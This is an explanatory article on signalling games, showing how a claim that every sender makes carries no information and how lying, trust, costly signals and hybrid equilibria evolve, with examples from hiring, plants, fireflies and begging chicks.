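# Why a signal that everyone sends carries no information, and when receivers can keep communication alive

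## What does it mean for a signal to carry information?

A signalling game is a simple mathematical model of communication. One party knows something, another has to act without that knowledge, and only a signal passes between them. Economists apply the model to job applications and advertising, biologists to alarm calls and courtship displays, and philosophers to how words could have first acquired meanings.

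When every job applicant claims to be excellent, the claim doesn't help an employer tell which ones are. Employers do best to ignore it, and once they do, applicants gain nothing by making it. Deception might therefore limit itself, because liars use up the trust they depend on, or it might also leave honest applicants with no one who believes them. To determine which happens, we need to define the information a signal gives its receiver and track how much remains as more senders abuse the signal.

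### Senders, receivers and acts

The philosopher David Lewis set out the standard model of signalling in his 1969 book *Convention*. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes it as follows. A state, meaning some fact about the world, occurs with a certain probability. The sender observes the state and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both then get payoffs that depend on the state and the act. A sender's strategy is a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns an act to each signal.

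A signal gets its meaning from the way its sender and receiver use it. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville illustrate this in *Signals that make a Difference* with a story from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston watched the British army and hung one lantern in the church steeple if it was coming by land, two if by sea. Paul Revere watched the steeple and rode out with the corresponding warning. The opposite code would have worked just as well if both men had used it.

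Lewis assumed rational players who want the same outcome. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection or simple trial-and-error learning can replace reasoning, so the model also applies to birds and bacteria. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) traces this work to two complementary sources. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 assumed a sender and a receiver and studied the channel between them, while Lewis assumed the channel and asked why senders and receivers would keep playing their roles. Both approaches matter here because communication can fail if the signal loses its connection with the state or if the receiver stops acting on it.

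### The applicant game

Job applicants, unlike Revere's sexton, often have a reason to deceive. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) includes a small game that captures this difference. The game's states and acts are labelled only "high" and "low", but it can be read as a hiring problem in which an employer meets applicants, 40% of them strong and 60% weak, and must accept or decline each one. In each cell below, the applicant's payoff comes first and the employer's second.

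| | Employer accepts | Employer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant (40%) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak applicant (60%) | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The employer wants to accept the strong and decline the weak. Strong applicants want the same thing. Weak applicants would rather get in, though only by a margin of 0.2; perhaps they have a decent job already. Before the employer decides, an applicant can say "I am strong" or say nothing. Neither costs anything or commits anyone to anything, which makes this a game of what economists call cheap talk. (Signals that cost something to send can behave quite differently.)

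A player's best response is the strategy that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player is doing. Such a game might settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) distinguishes two extreme kinds. In a separating equilibrium, senders in different states send different signals, and the receiver learns the state exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, senders in every state send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing. Sobel also defines a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's signal does not depend on the state and the receiver's act does not depend on the signal. The signals can still vary, for example if senders in every state choose their words by tossing the same coin.

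The applicant game has no separating equilibrium. Suppose that only strong applicants say "I am strong" and that the employer accepts exactly those who say it. A weak applicant then gets 0.8 by keeping quiet and 1 by making the claim, so honesty is not a best response. Pooling, however, is an equilibrium. If everyone makes the claim, the employer is right 40% of the time by accepting everyone and 60% of the time by declining everyone. The employer therefore declines everyone, and no applicant can do better by changing what they say.

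Pooling leaves both sides worse off. Huttegger and colleagues calculate that the sender averages 0.48 and the receiver 0.6, compared with 0.88 and 1 if signals separated the states. Applicants as a group would gain from honesty, but each weak applicant would gain a little more by lying while the others were honest.

Pooling can also arise without a conflict of interest, so an uninformative signal doesn't prove that anyone has lied. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers partners who want exactly the same thing in a world where one state occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who ignores all signals and always does the act suited to that state succeeds 90% of the time. If half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other, a receiver who starts acting on the signals succeeds only 50% of the time.

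### Information as a change in probabilities

*Signals* (Skyrms, 2008 draft) measures the information in a signal by how far the signal changes the probabilities of states. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) explains that "changes" here means only that a state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without the signal. The signal need not affect the state itself, just as a lantern that signals the British army's route does not alter that route.

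Bayes' rule gives the probability of a state once the signal has arrived:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

Here P(signal) is the overall frequency of the signal, which is the sum of P(signal | state) × P(state) over all the states. Now suppose that senders use the signal equally often in every state, with some frequency c greater than zero. The top of the fraction is c × P(state). The bottom is c times the sum of the probabilities of all the states, and since those add up to 1, the bottom is simply c. The two c's cancel, leaving

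P(state | signal) = P(state).

A signal leaves the receiver's probability for every state unchanged if and only if senders use it equally often in every state.

This argument does not require c to be 1. Everyone sending the signal is just the most familiar way for the frequencies to be equal. A signal that one applicant in a hundred sends also carries no information if strong and weak applicants are equally likely to send it. A signal that 94% of applicants send can still be informative to the employer if the 6% who don't send it are all weak.

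When everyone says "I am strong", Bayes' rule does not determine what the employer should believe about an applicant who stays silent, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Battigalli (2025) makes the general point in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium* that the rule does not determine beliefs about signals nobody sends. The pooling equilibrium above also needs the employer to decline silent applicants, which is a reasonable assumption but does not follow from Bayes' rule.

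To put a number on information, Calcott and colleagues follow Skyrms and start with a single signal and a single state. If the British are equally likely to come by land or sea, one lantern raises the probability of "land" from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, and its logarithm to base 2 is 1, so the lantern supplies 1 bit. A signal that changes nothing has a ratio of 1 and supplies 0 bits. Averaging over the states, and then over the signals according to how often senders use them, gives the mutual information between signals and states:

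I = Σ P(signal) × Σ P(state | signal) × log₂ [P(state | signal) ÷ P(state)]

The inner sum runs over states and the outer one over signals. Fleuret (2024) shows that mutual information also equals the receiver's uncertainty about the state before receiving the signal, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Mutual information is zero exactly when signals and states are independent.

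### How the claim fades

Suppose all strong applicants say "I am strong", and let q be the share of weak applicants who say it too. Claimants then make up 0.4 + 0.6q of all applicants, and the probability that a claimant is strong is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6q). The last column of the table gives the average payoff of an employer who trusts the claim, accepting everyone who makes it and declining everyone else. An employer who declines everybody averages 0.6, whatever q is.

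| Share q of weak applicants who claim | Share of all applicants who claim | Probability that a claimant is strong | Mutual information (bits) | Payoff from trusting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The claim loses information gradually as more weak applicants make it, but the early liars have the largest effect, with the first third removing more than half of the information. The employer's best decision, however, changes at a threshold, because accepting a claimant is worthwhile only while that claimant is more likely to be strong than weak. At q = 2/3, when two-thirds of weak applicants make the claim, the odds are even and trusting it does no better than declining everybody. Beyond that point trusting it does worse,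 so the employer should stop acting on the claim while about a third of weak applicants are still honest.

At q = 0.9 the signal still carries 0.05 bits, but this information is worth nothing to an employer who already plans to decline everyone. Nearly all of it comes from the 6% of applicants who stay silent, and very little from the claim itself. Silence identifies an applicant as weak with certainty, but the employer would have declined that applicant anyway.

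Godfrey-Smith's main objection to Skyrms's account of content is that a receiver needs to know how probable the states are now, and learning how far those probabilities have moved doesn't help any further. This applies to the employer, whose choice depends on whether the probability of strength is above one half. A rise from 0.40 to 0.43 is information in Skyrms's sense, but it doesn't change what the employer should do.

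### Information carried and information used

Skyrms separates the information a signal carries about the state from the information it carries about the receiver's act. The first depends on the sender's habits, the second on the receiver's. If an employer rejects every applicant, the applicants' signals carry no information about the employer's act, however honest the applicants are.

The game has Nash equilibria in which signals carry some information but the employer doesn't act on it. This is a small correction to Huttegger and colleagues, who write that the game's only Nash equilibria are pooling ones, in which signals are independent of the states. When q = 0.9 and the employer declines everybody, applicants get the same payoff whatever they say, so none of them gains by changing. The employer can't gain either, because claimants are still more likely to be weak than strong. This is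 therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its signals carry 0.05 bits about the state. The same holds for any q from 2/3 up to 1. The game has no equilibrium in which the employer acts on the signal, so some information can remain even after communication has ended.

Signals can match acts perfectly without guiding anyone. Calcott and colleagues imagine an organism with two internal channels that always have the same value, only one of which connects to the part that acts. By Skyrms's measure, both carry the same information about the act, and a parasite could eavesdrop on either. But only interfering with the connected channel would change what the organism does, so they propose measuring the use of a signal by intervention, which means changing the signal while holding the state fixed and seeing whether the act changes.

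The test is helpful when every weak applicant lies, so that all applicants claim to be strong, and a gullible employer keeps accepting them. Because the signal never varies, the record of past hirings shows no mutual information between signals and acts. But if the claim were deleted from one application, the employer would reject it. The employer is therefore relying completely on a signal that carries no information about strength. Equilibrium analysis leaves such cases out because it assumes that receivers' beliefs match what senders do.

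Mutual information also doesn't measure success or truth. Shea and colleagues point out that signals can identify every state perfectly while the receiver always responds with the worst possible act, and the informational content is the same as if the receiver had responded well. A weak applicant who says "I am strong" is lying in the ordinary sense, but when q is 1/3, the informational content of the claim is "strong with probability two-thirds", which is accurate. To allow for false signals, Shea and colleagues define a second kind of content, functional content, which depends on the states in which using a signal benefits both sides and so keeps it in use. A vervet monkey's snake alarm means "snake" in this sense even if most alarms are false.

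### How strategies spread

An equilibrium is a place where nobody has a reason to move. Whether a population would ever arrive there is another matter, and the usual first model for it is replicator dynamics. A strategy that earns more than the population average becomes more common, one that earns less becomes rarer, and the speed depends on the size of the gap. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, then

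dx/dt = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population).

Skyrms notes that the equation can describe genetic inheritance, imitation of successful people, or a limiting case of reinforcement learning. It treats the population as effectively infinite and, as Huttegger and colleagues caution, leaves out mutation and chance, which can matter a good deal in signalling games. When senders and receivers form separate populations, each has its own equations, and the payoffs in one depend on the current mix of strategies in the other.

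Suppose applicants follow one of two plans, "claim only if strong" or "always claim", and all employers trust the claim for now. The honest plan earns 0.88 on average and the dishonest one earns 1. If x is the share of applicants on the dishonest plan, which here equals q, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.12 × x × (1 − x). Lying spreads slowly while liars are rare, fastest when they are half the population, and slowly again when few honest applicants remain to convert. Liars still earn more than honest applicants at q = 2/3, and will continue to until employers change their behaviour.

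## What happens when receivers stop responding?

Employers can change their behaviour too. Suppose a share y of them trust the claim "I am strong", while the rest decline everybody. A weak applicant who stays silent gets 0.8 from both kinds of employer. One who lies gets 1 from a trusting employer and 0.8 from a sceptical one. The average gain from lying is therefore 0.2 × y, which falls to zero when no employer trusts the claim.

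### How trust runs out

If both sides follow replicator dynamics, the share q of weak applicants who lie and the share y of employers who trust change as follows:

dq/dt = 0.12 × y × q × (1 − q)

dy/dt = (0.4 − 0.6q) × y × (1 − y)

The 0.12 is the gain of 0.2 multiplied by the 60% of applicants who are weak. The bracket in the second equation is the payoff from trusting, 1 − 0.6q, minus the 0.6 an employer earns by declining everybody. It is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when q is above 2/3.

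In the first equation, q can never fall, so lying spreads as long as any employers trust the claim. Trust grows at first, because a mostly honest claim is useful to employers. Once two-thirds of weak applicants lie, trust starts to shrink and never recovers. The quantity q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.2 × (1 − y)^0.12 stays constant, so it can be used to calculate where a population ends up.

| Weak applicants lying at the start | Employers trusting at the start | Highest level of trust | Weak applicants lying at the end | Employers trusting at the end |
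|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 90% | 0% |

The population that starts out most honest ends up with the most liars, because its employers trust for longer and lying stays profitable. In the last row, lying stalls at about 90%, the equilibrium in which signals still carry 0.05 bits that no employer uses. The exact figures assume that both sides adapt at the same speed. If employers adapted faster, more weak applicants would stay honest, but the share of liars would still have to pass two-thirds before trust began to fall.

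Weak applicants end up earning 0.8, the same as if they had stayed silent from the start. Strong applicants, who never lied, drop from 1 to 0, and employers drop from nearly 1 to 0.6.

### What follows from the collapse

The argument that communication is safe because deception limits itself combines three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

A signal that everyone sends never carries information. This follows from Bayes' rule alone and doesn't depend on how anyone adapts.

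The gains from deception are self-limiting only if receivers respond. If employers never find out how their hires turned out, or can't act on what they find, y stays the same and liars keep gaining 0.2. Even when employers do adapt, the profit from lying shrinks but the number of liars doesn't.

Communication doesn't necessarily survive when receivers stop responding. Once employers decline everybody, applicants who always claim to be strong and those who claim it only when it's true both average 0.48. With y at zero, the equation for q gives no change. Selection no longer favors lying, but it doesn't favor honesty either.

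When receivers stop responding, the players are at or near a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that every cheap-talk game has one. If signals are unrelated to the state, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender loses nothing by choosing them at random. In the applicant game, neither side can fix this alone. A weak applicant who becomes honest gains nothing, and an employer who starts trusting applicants while q is above 2/3 loses.

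Players won't necessarily stay in a babbling equilibrium. Skyrms reports a proof that simple reinforcement learning leads to perfect signalling with probability one when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing and there are two equally likely states, even though babbling is also an equilibrium in that game. In the applicant game, the two sides don't have identical interests. If employers started responding again, applicants would again benefit from lying, so the current lack of benefit from lying isn't enough by itself to restart communication. Some other games with conflicting interests settle into a lasting mixture of honest and lying senders, but the applicant game doesn't allow this.

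### A worthless signal that everyone pays for

Receivers don't always stop responding to a signal that carries no information. Suppose that 60% of applicants are strong instead of 40%, and that making the claim now costs something, perhaps the fee for a certificate that anyone can buy. The other payoffs stay the same. If every applicant buys the certificate, an employer who sees one still puts the probability that the applicant is strong at 60%, which is already high enough to accept.

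Suppose also that employers would reject any applicant without a certificate, taking them to be weak. If the fee is c, a strong applicant gets 1 − c with the certificate and 0 without it, while a weak applicant gets 1 − c with it and 0.8 without it. Both types buy it if c is below 0.2, so the result is a pooling equilibrium.

When every applicant buys a certificate at a fee of 0.1, applicants get 0.9 each and employers average 0.6. If nobody bought certificates and employers accepted everyone, applicants would get 1 and employers would still average 0.6. That is also an equilibrium, so the entire fee is wasted. But no applicant can avoid the fee alone, because the first one without a certificate would look weak to employers.

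Because everyone in this equilibrium has a certificate, Bayes' rule does not restrict what employers believe about someone without one. The equilibrium requires only that they put the chance that such a person is strong at one half or less.

Occasional mistakes would test that belief. If strong and weak applicants forgot the certificate equally often, 60% of those without one would be strong. Employers should then accept them, and applicants would have no reason to pay for a certificate. Employers are right to reject applicants without one only if weak applicants lack it at least one and a half times as often as strong ones.

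There is some reason to expect weak applicants to go without the certificate more often than strong ones. With the fee at 0.1, a strong applicant who goes without it loses 0.9 and a weak one loses only 0.1, so weak applicants have less reason to be careful about getting it. They also have more reason to skip it deliberately and hope that employers overlook its absence. A weak applicant does better without it if more than half of employers would overlook this, while a strong applicant needs more than 90% of them to do so.

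Evolution gives weaker support to the harsh reading of a missing certificate. As long as everyone has a certificate, employers who would overlook a missing one earn as much as those who wouldn't, so the share of tolerant employers can drift. If it drifts past one half, weak applicants are the first to stop paying for certificates. A missing certificate is then a sign of weakness, which favours the stricter employers again. The arrangement therefore tends to correct itself, but it could still break down if the share of tolerant employers passed 90% before employers had learned which applicants were going without certificates.

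### Does lying hold itself in check?

Outside such models, people disagree about how fragile communication is. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, the essayist Zack Davis takes the more pessimistic view. Davis argues that a lie needs a shared convention to exploit, just as a hole needs material around it, and that enough lies destroy the convention. The strongest version of this view is that no language could consist mostly of lies, because nobody could learn what its words were supposed to mean.

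One reader replied to Davis that liars have existed for thousands of years and people still understand each other most of the time. Lying works less well the more people do it, which keeps it from taking over.

Another reader answers the strong version with a counterexample in which people describe the colour of a rock truthfully 40% of the time and name a random wrong colour the other 60%. Most of their descriptions are false, but hearing one still helps a listener guess the colour. If there are ten equally likely colours, hearing "red" raises the probability that the rock is red from 10% to 40% and lowers the probability of each other colour to under 7%. Each description carries about 0.45 bits of information on average.

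This refutes the claim that a language of mostly false sentences is impossible, but it relies on liars who don't care which wrong colour the listener believes a rock to be. If they all wanted rocks to pass for gold-coloured and always said "gold", hearing that word would raise the probability that the rock is gold-coloured only from 10% to about 16%. Having ten colours also helps. The applicant game has only two states, and employers stop acting on the claim as soon as more than half of claimants are weak.

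The example also assumes that 60% of messages are lies, but the dispute is about what would keep lying at that level. The counter-pressure in the reader's reply is real, and it also drives y down in the applicant game. But it works by making listeners less responsive to honest speakers as well as liars. A comment on *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, another essay by Davis, gives three options for listeners who can't easily tell deceivers from everyone else. They can put up with being misled, trust the whole network less and lose much of the value of its honest messages, or put more effort into filtering out the deceivers. Employers in the applicant game can't filter out or punish liars. Such remedies, along with the many occasions when speakers have no reason to lie, may do much to explain why people still talk to each other after thousands of years.

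In a recent biological model, counter-pressure ends deception but does not save communication. When a caterpillar attacks a tomato plant, other tomato plants connected to it by underground fungi produce more defensive enzymes. Some biologists have proposed that the attacked plant sends a warning. In *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, Scott, Kiers and West (2025) asked whether natural selection could maintain such a signal.

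In Scott and colleagues' model, plants live in small patches. An attacked plant can use some of its resources to warn its neighbours, which can then use some of theirs on defences that reduce the damage they suffer. They found that honest warnings don't last, because they help the sender's competitors. This holds even though neighbouring plants are often relatives. When seeds stay close to home, the relatives that a warning helps also compete for space with the sender's other relatives, and this competition cancels the benefit of helping them.

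A plant can do better for a while by sending false alarms. If it signals an attack when there is none, its neighbours waste resources on defence, which leaves more room for its own offspring. Selection then favours neighbours that ignore the signal, and the false alarms lose their benefit. Scott and colleagues conclude that dishonest signalling would only be temporary. After it ends, the plants no longer signal at all.

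In this model, honest warnings would disappear even if no plant ever sent a false one. The model therefore illustrates why honest warnings don't return when false ones stop, but it is a poor example of liars ruining a working system. No one has yet observed dishonest signalling between plants, or tested for it.

Information can still reach the neighbours in other ways. Attacked plants may release chemicals because suppressing them would do the plants more harm than good, or the fungus may detect the attack and signal it. The fungus trades nutrients for the plants' carbon, so it benefits from keeping them healthy. In the model, selection never favours a fungus that raises false alarms. Plants could also sustain honest signals if they could direct warnings specifically to relatives. Scott and colleagues add that false alarms can persist in other species if they are rare enough. Fork-tailed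 drongos, African birds that warn meerkats of predators, sometimes give false alarms and steal the food that the fleeing meerkats leave behind.

### Does an expected lie still deceive?

If receivers know how often senders lie and allow for it, it's unclear whether senders are still deceiving them. Philosophers have debated this mostly using the example of fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

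In Davis's simplified version, a male approaches a patch of forest that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash always means a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, the male's probability for a predator drops from 1/6 to 0 even though he is meeting one, which is deception on almost any definition.

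Now suppose that all predators flash and that males have adapted to this. Mates and predators together make up half of all cases, so after a flash the probability of a mate is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and the probability of a predator is 1/3. The flash rules out an empty patch but leaves mates twice as likely as predators, as they were before. When a predator sends the flash, the male's probability for a predator doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, so his belief becomes more accurate.

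Receivers who know how often senders lie can still be harmed by individual lies. A commenter on Davis's essay imagines a population that is 49% good and 51% evil, in which everyone tells the truth except for 2% of the population, who are evil but claim to be good. Someone who answers yes to "Are you good?" is then good with 96% probability, but a listener who knows all of these figures may still befriend an evil liar. In the applicant game, an employer who knows that a third of weak applicants lie should still trust the claim, so every liar who meets that employer gets hired.

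Brian Skyrms counted the adapted flash as deceptive. In the 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms defined misinformation as a signal that lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Deception is misinformation that a sender sends systematically, to its own benefit and at the receiver's expense. The predator's flash is misinformation because it raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when no mate is there.

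Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that Skyrms's definition of misinformation covers too much. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift one and find it empty. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has increased. By Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't under the cup you lifted.

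Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. By this standard, the predator's flash misled males when the mimicry was new, but no longer does once the males have adapted. Fallis and Lewis accept this result and call the predator at that stage sneaky, but not deceptive.

Their proposal depends on how one measures accuracy. Another commenter on Davis's essay describes a traveller looking for something that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. The traveller knows that two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth and one-third point in the opposite direction to hinder the search. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the traveller's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the traveller walks directly away from the object.

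By a measure based only on the probability of the true state, this is an improvement. By the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all the states, it is a loss, because the total error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The hostile witness has deceived the traveller, so the first measure is wrong here. The example also suggests looking at the probability that guides the receiver's act. For the firefly, that includes the probability of a mate, which the predator's flash increases.

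Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that signals should not be judged one at a time. Sender and receiver together run a channel that turns states into acts, and each has an interest in how it works. Martínez examines a game that Skyrms used to argue that universal deception could be an equilibrium. In two of its three states, the sender wants the receiver to take a compromise act, which gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8. If the receiver knew the exact state, it could choose the act that was best for itself, and would then get 10 while the sender got 2. The sender therefore uses the same signal in both states, and the receiver takes the compromise act.

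Neither side could do better in this game without the other doing worse. Martínez also constructs a channel that lies exactly halfway between the sender's favourite outcome and the receiver's. Some of its signals still count as deceptive under both Skyrms's definition and the accuracy test of Fallis and Lewis. It seems odd to accuse the sender of manipulation when an impartial designer might have chosen the same arrangement. Martínez points out that receivers have power too, because they can refuse to act as senders want.

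This is a good argument against reading exploitation into every vague signal. Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about Skyrms's game for a different reason: a sender who reports "state 1 or state 2" has told the truth, but not all of it. The argument gives much less reason to doubt that the firefly predator is exploiting its prey. Godfrey-Smith separates the uses of a signal that keep it going from those that would undermine it if they became more common. Among fireflies, mates sustain the male's response and predators exploit it, whereas in Skyrms's game every use of the shared signal helps to sustain it.

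The adapted predator seems to be lying because its flash seems to mean "mate". But Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that, on Skyrms's original theory, the flash can't be false. On that theory, a signal's content is the list of all the states in which senders use it. A false signal would have to be sent in a state that isn't on the list, which is impossible. Once predators flash, the flash means "mate or predator", which is always true.

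Birch proposes taking a signal's content from the nearest separating equilibrium, even if the population isn't there. The applicant game has no separating equilibrium, but a slightly different game does, in which weak applicants get 1 instead of 0.8 when declined. They would then have nothing to gain by lying, and "I am strong" could mean that the applicant is strong.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, instead take a signal's meaning from its use in situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. "Wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cries wolf, even if most of the cries are his, and "Rolex" doesn't get its meaning from people who sell fakes. The firefly's flash means "I am a receptive female of your species" because that is what it conveys between mates. When a predator sends it, the content is false, however well the males have adapted.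 They add that false signals aren't a marginal case, since in some species most alarm calls are false.

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis also offer a new account of content, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver after all. That seems the better answer for the fireflies, but it has a limit when communication collapses. Skyrms and Barrett's account requires that people or animals still use the signal in some situations of common interest. If only deceivers used it, the account would no longer assign it a meaning, so the signal could not be false.

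Separating lying from deceiving, as Sobel does, resolves some of this disagreement. A lie is a statement that is false according to the accepted meaning of its words. A message deceives if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and it does damage if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. Sellers who exaggerate to buyers who fully discount the exaggeration are therefore lying without deceiving anyone.

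Applied to a weak applicant who says "I am strong", or who buys the certificate if people understand it to mean the same thing, these definitions give different verdicts in the cases above:

| Case | Is it a lie? | Does it deceive? | Does it do damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of weak applicants lie, and employers trust the claim | Yes | Yes, because silence would have revealed the weakness | Yes |
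| 90% of weak applicants lie, and employers decline everybody | Yes | Yes, for the same reason | No, because the employer declines either way |
| Everyone makes the free claim, and employers would read silence the same way | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone buys the certificate, and employers would read its absence as weakness | Yes | Yes, because going without would have revealed the weakness | Yes |

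In the last two cases, everyone sends the same signal, so it carries no information. The cases differ only in what employers would have believed about an applicant who didn't send it.

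## Why do honest and dishonest senders often coexist?

When saying "I am strong" takes no effort, liars have no reason to return to honesty after employers stop trusting them. They do have a reason if making the claim lowers every applicant's payoff by a small amount c, perhaps because it takes time to put together a portfolio. If no employer trusts the claim, a weak applicant who makes it gets 0.8 − c, while one who stays silent still gets 0.8.

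### From collapse to cycle

If a share y of employers trust the claim, a weak applicant who lies gains 0.2 × y on average and loses c. Lying therefore spreads while y is above c ÷ 0.2 and declines while y is below it. When c is 0.1, that threshold is one half. As before, trust grows while fewer than two-thirds of weak applicants lie and shrinks while more than two-thirds do.

Under these rules, lying and trust rise and fall in a cycle. While most employers trust the claim, weak applicants gain by lying, so lying spreads. Once more than two-thirds of weak applicants lie, employers do better by declining everyone, so trust falls. When fewer than half of employers still trust the claim, making it leaves a weak applicant worse off on average, so lying declines. Eventually liars are rare enough that employers do better by trusting the claim again.

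The replicator equation for trust is the same as in the free game, and the one for lying differs only by the −c:

dq/dt = 0.6 × (0.2y − c) × q × (1 − q)

For c between 0 and 0.2, the quantity q^0.4 × (1 − q)^0.2 × y^(0.6c) × (1 − y)^(0.12 − 0.6c) stays constant, and the population keeps returning to its starting point. The next table uses the same three starting points as the table for the free game, but with c = 0.1.

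| Weak applicants lying at the start | Employers trusting at the start | Range of lying | Range of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% to 99% | under 0.001% to over 99.999% |
| 50% | 90% | 39% to 88% | 5% to 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% to 81% | 17% to 83% |

In the free game, trust ended at zero from all three starting points. Here it always recovers, although the population that starts out most honest goes through extreme swings. The table assumes that strong applicants always make the claim. In its first two rows, trust sometimes drops below 10%, and at that level even a strong applicant would do better to skip the claim and avoid its cost. If enough applicants stopped making the claim during such a slump, it could disappear altogether.

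### The hybrid equilibrium

The cycles run around a point where neither side has a reason to change. Employers do equally well by trusting the claim or declining everybody when q = 2/3, as in the free game. Weak applicants do equally well by lying or staying silent when 0.2 × y = c, or y = 5c. Strong applicants still prefer to make the claim, because it earns them y − c, which is 4c at this point, and silence earns 0.

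Honest and dishonest senders can coexist in a hybrid equilibrium, in which some senders lie and receivers respond only part of the time. In hiring, for example, the result is the same whether two-thirds of weak applicants always lie or every weak applicant lies two-thirds of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which no applicant makes the claim, because nobody pays for a claim that every employer ignores.

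| Cost of the claim | Weak applicants who make it | Employers who trust it | Average for strong applicants | Average for all applicants | Average for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 or more | 0% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 2/3 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2/3 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 2/3 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 2/3 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | none | 100% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
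| 0.50 | none | 100% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Above a cost of 0.2, lying would lose money even if every employer trusted the claim, so complete honesty becomes an equilibrium. It remains one until the cost reaches 1, when strong applicants would stop making the claim too.

As the cost of the claim, c, falls below 0.2, the share of liars stays at two-thirds and trust falls. The share of liars has to leave employers indifferent between trusting a claim and ignoring it, and employers' payoffs don't include c. Trust has to leave weak applicants indifferent between lying and not lying, and when lying costs almost nothing, even a few trusting employers make it worthwhile. As c approaches zero, so does trust, and the hybrid equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the free game in which signals carry information that no employer uses.

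A hybrid equilibrium requires receivers who would refuse if they learned nothing from the signal, so a low cost isn't always enough to produce one. The certificate in the previous section also cost less than 0.2, but every weak applicant bought it because employers would accept its holder even if they learned nothing from it.

### Who benefits from partial honesty?

At a cost of 0.1, communication survives in some respects. The claim carries 0.17 bits of information about an applicant's strength, and half of employers act on it. Strong applicants receive an average payoff of 0.4, whereas they would get nothing if employers ignored their claims.

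Employers, however, average 0.6, the same as they would get by declining everybody. A trusting employer hires all the strong applicants and an equal number of weak ones, so the good and bad decisions that trust adds cancel out. Whenever some receivers respond to a signal and others ignore it, both options must do equally well on average. If reading the claims took employers any effort, they would keep reading them only if fewer than two-thirds of weak applicants lied.

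Employers' decisions carry less information about strength than the signal does. Overall, employers accept 50% of strong applicants and 33% of weak ones, so their decisions carry only about 0.02 bits. In this equilibrium, the signal wins some jobs for strong applicants, but the employers who provide those jobs get no net benefit. Raising the signal's cost from 0.1 to 0.25 would help both employers and strong applicants, and leave weak applicants' payoff at 0.8.

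### Begging chicks and the handicap principle

Biologists have long asked how signals can stay honest when senders would gain by lying. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that reliable signals must handicap the sender, as a peacock's tail does. John Maynard Smith turned the idea into a simple game in 1991. In the story behind the game's name, as summarised in the University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, a wounded officer must decide whether to give his last water to a wounded soldier who begs for it.

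In the usual version of the Sir Philip Sidney game, the sender is a chick and the receiver is its parent. The chick knows whether it is needy or healthy and can beg, which reduces its fitness by c. The parent sees only whether the chick begs, and either feeds it or keeps the food. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015), an unfed chick loses a if it is needy and a smaller amount b if it is healthy, while a parent that feeds its chick loses d. A proportion p of chicks are needy. Because the two are relatives, each also values the other's fitness at a fraction k of its own.

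The parent wants to feed only needy chicks if k × a is greater than d and k × b is smaller than d. A healthy chick nevertheless wants the food if b is greater than k × d, its share of the parent's loss. From these payoffs follow the conditions for the two kinds of communication:

- Complete honesty is an equilibrium if c lies between b − k × d and a − k × d, so that begging is worth its cost to needy chicks but not to healthy ones.
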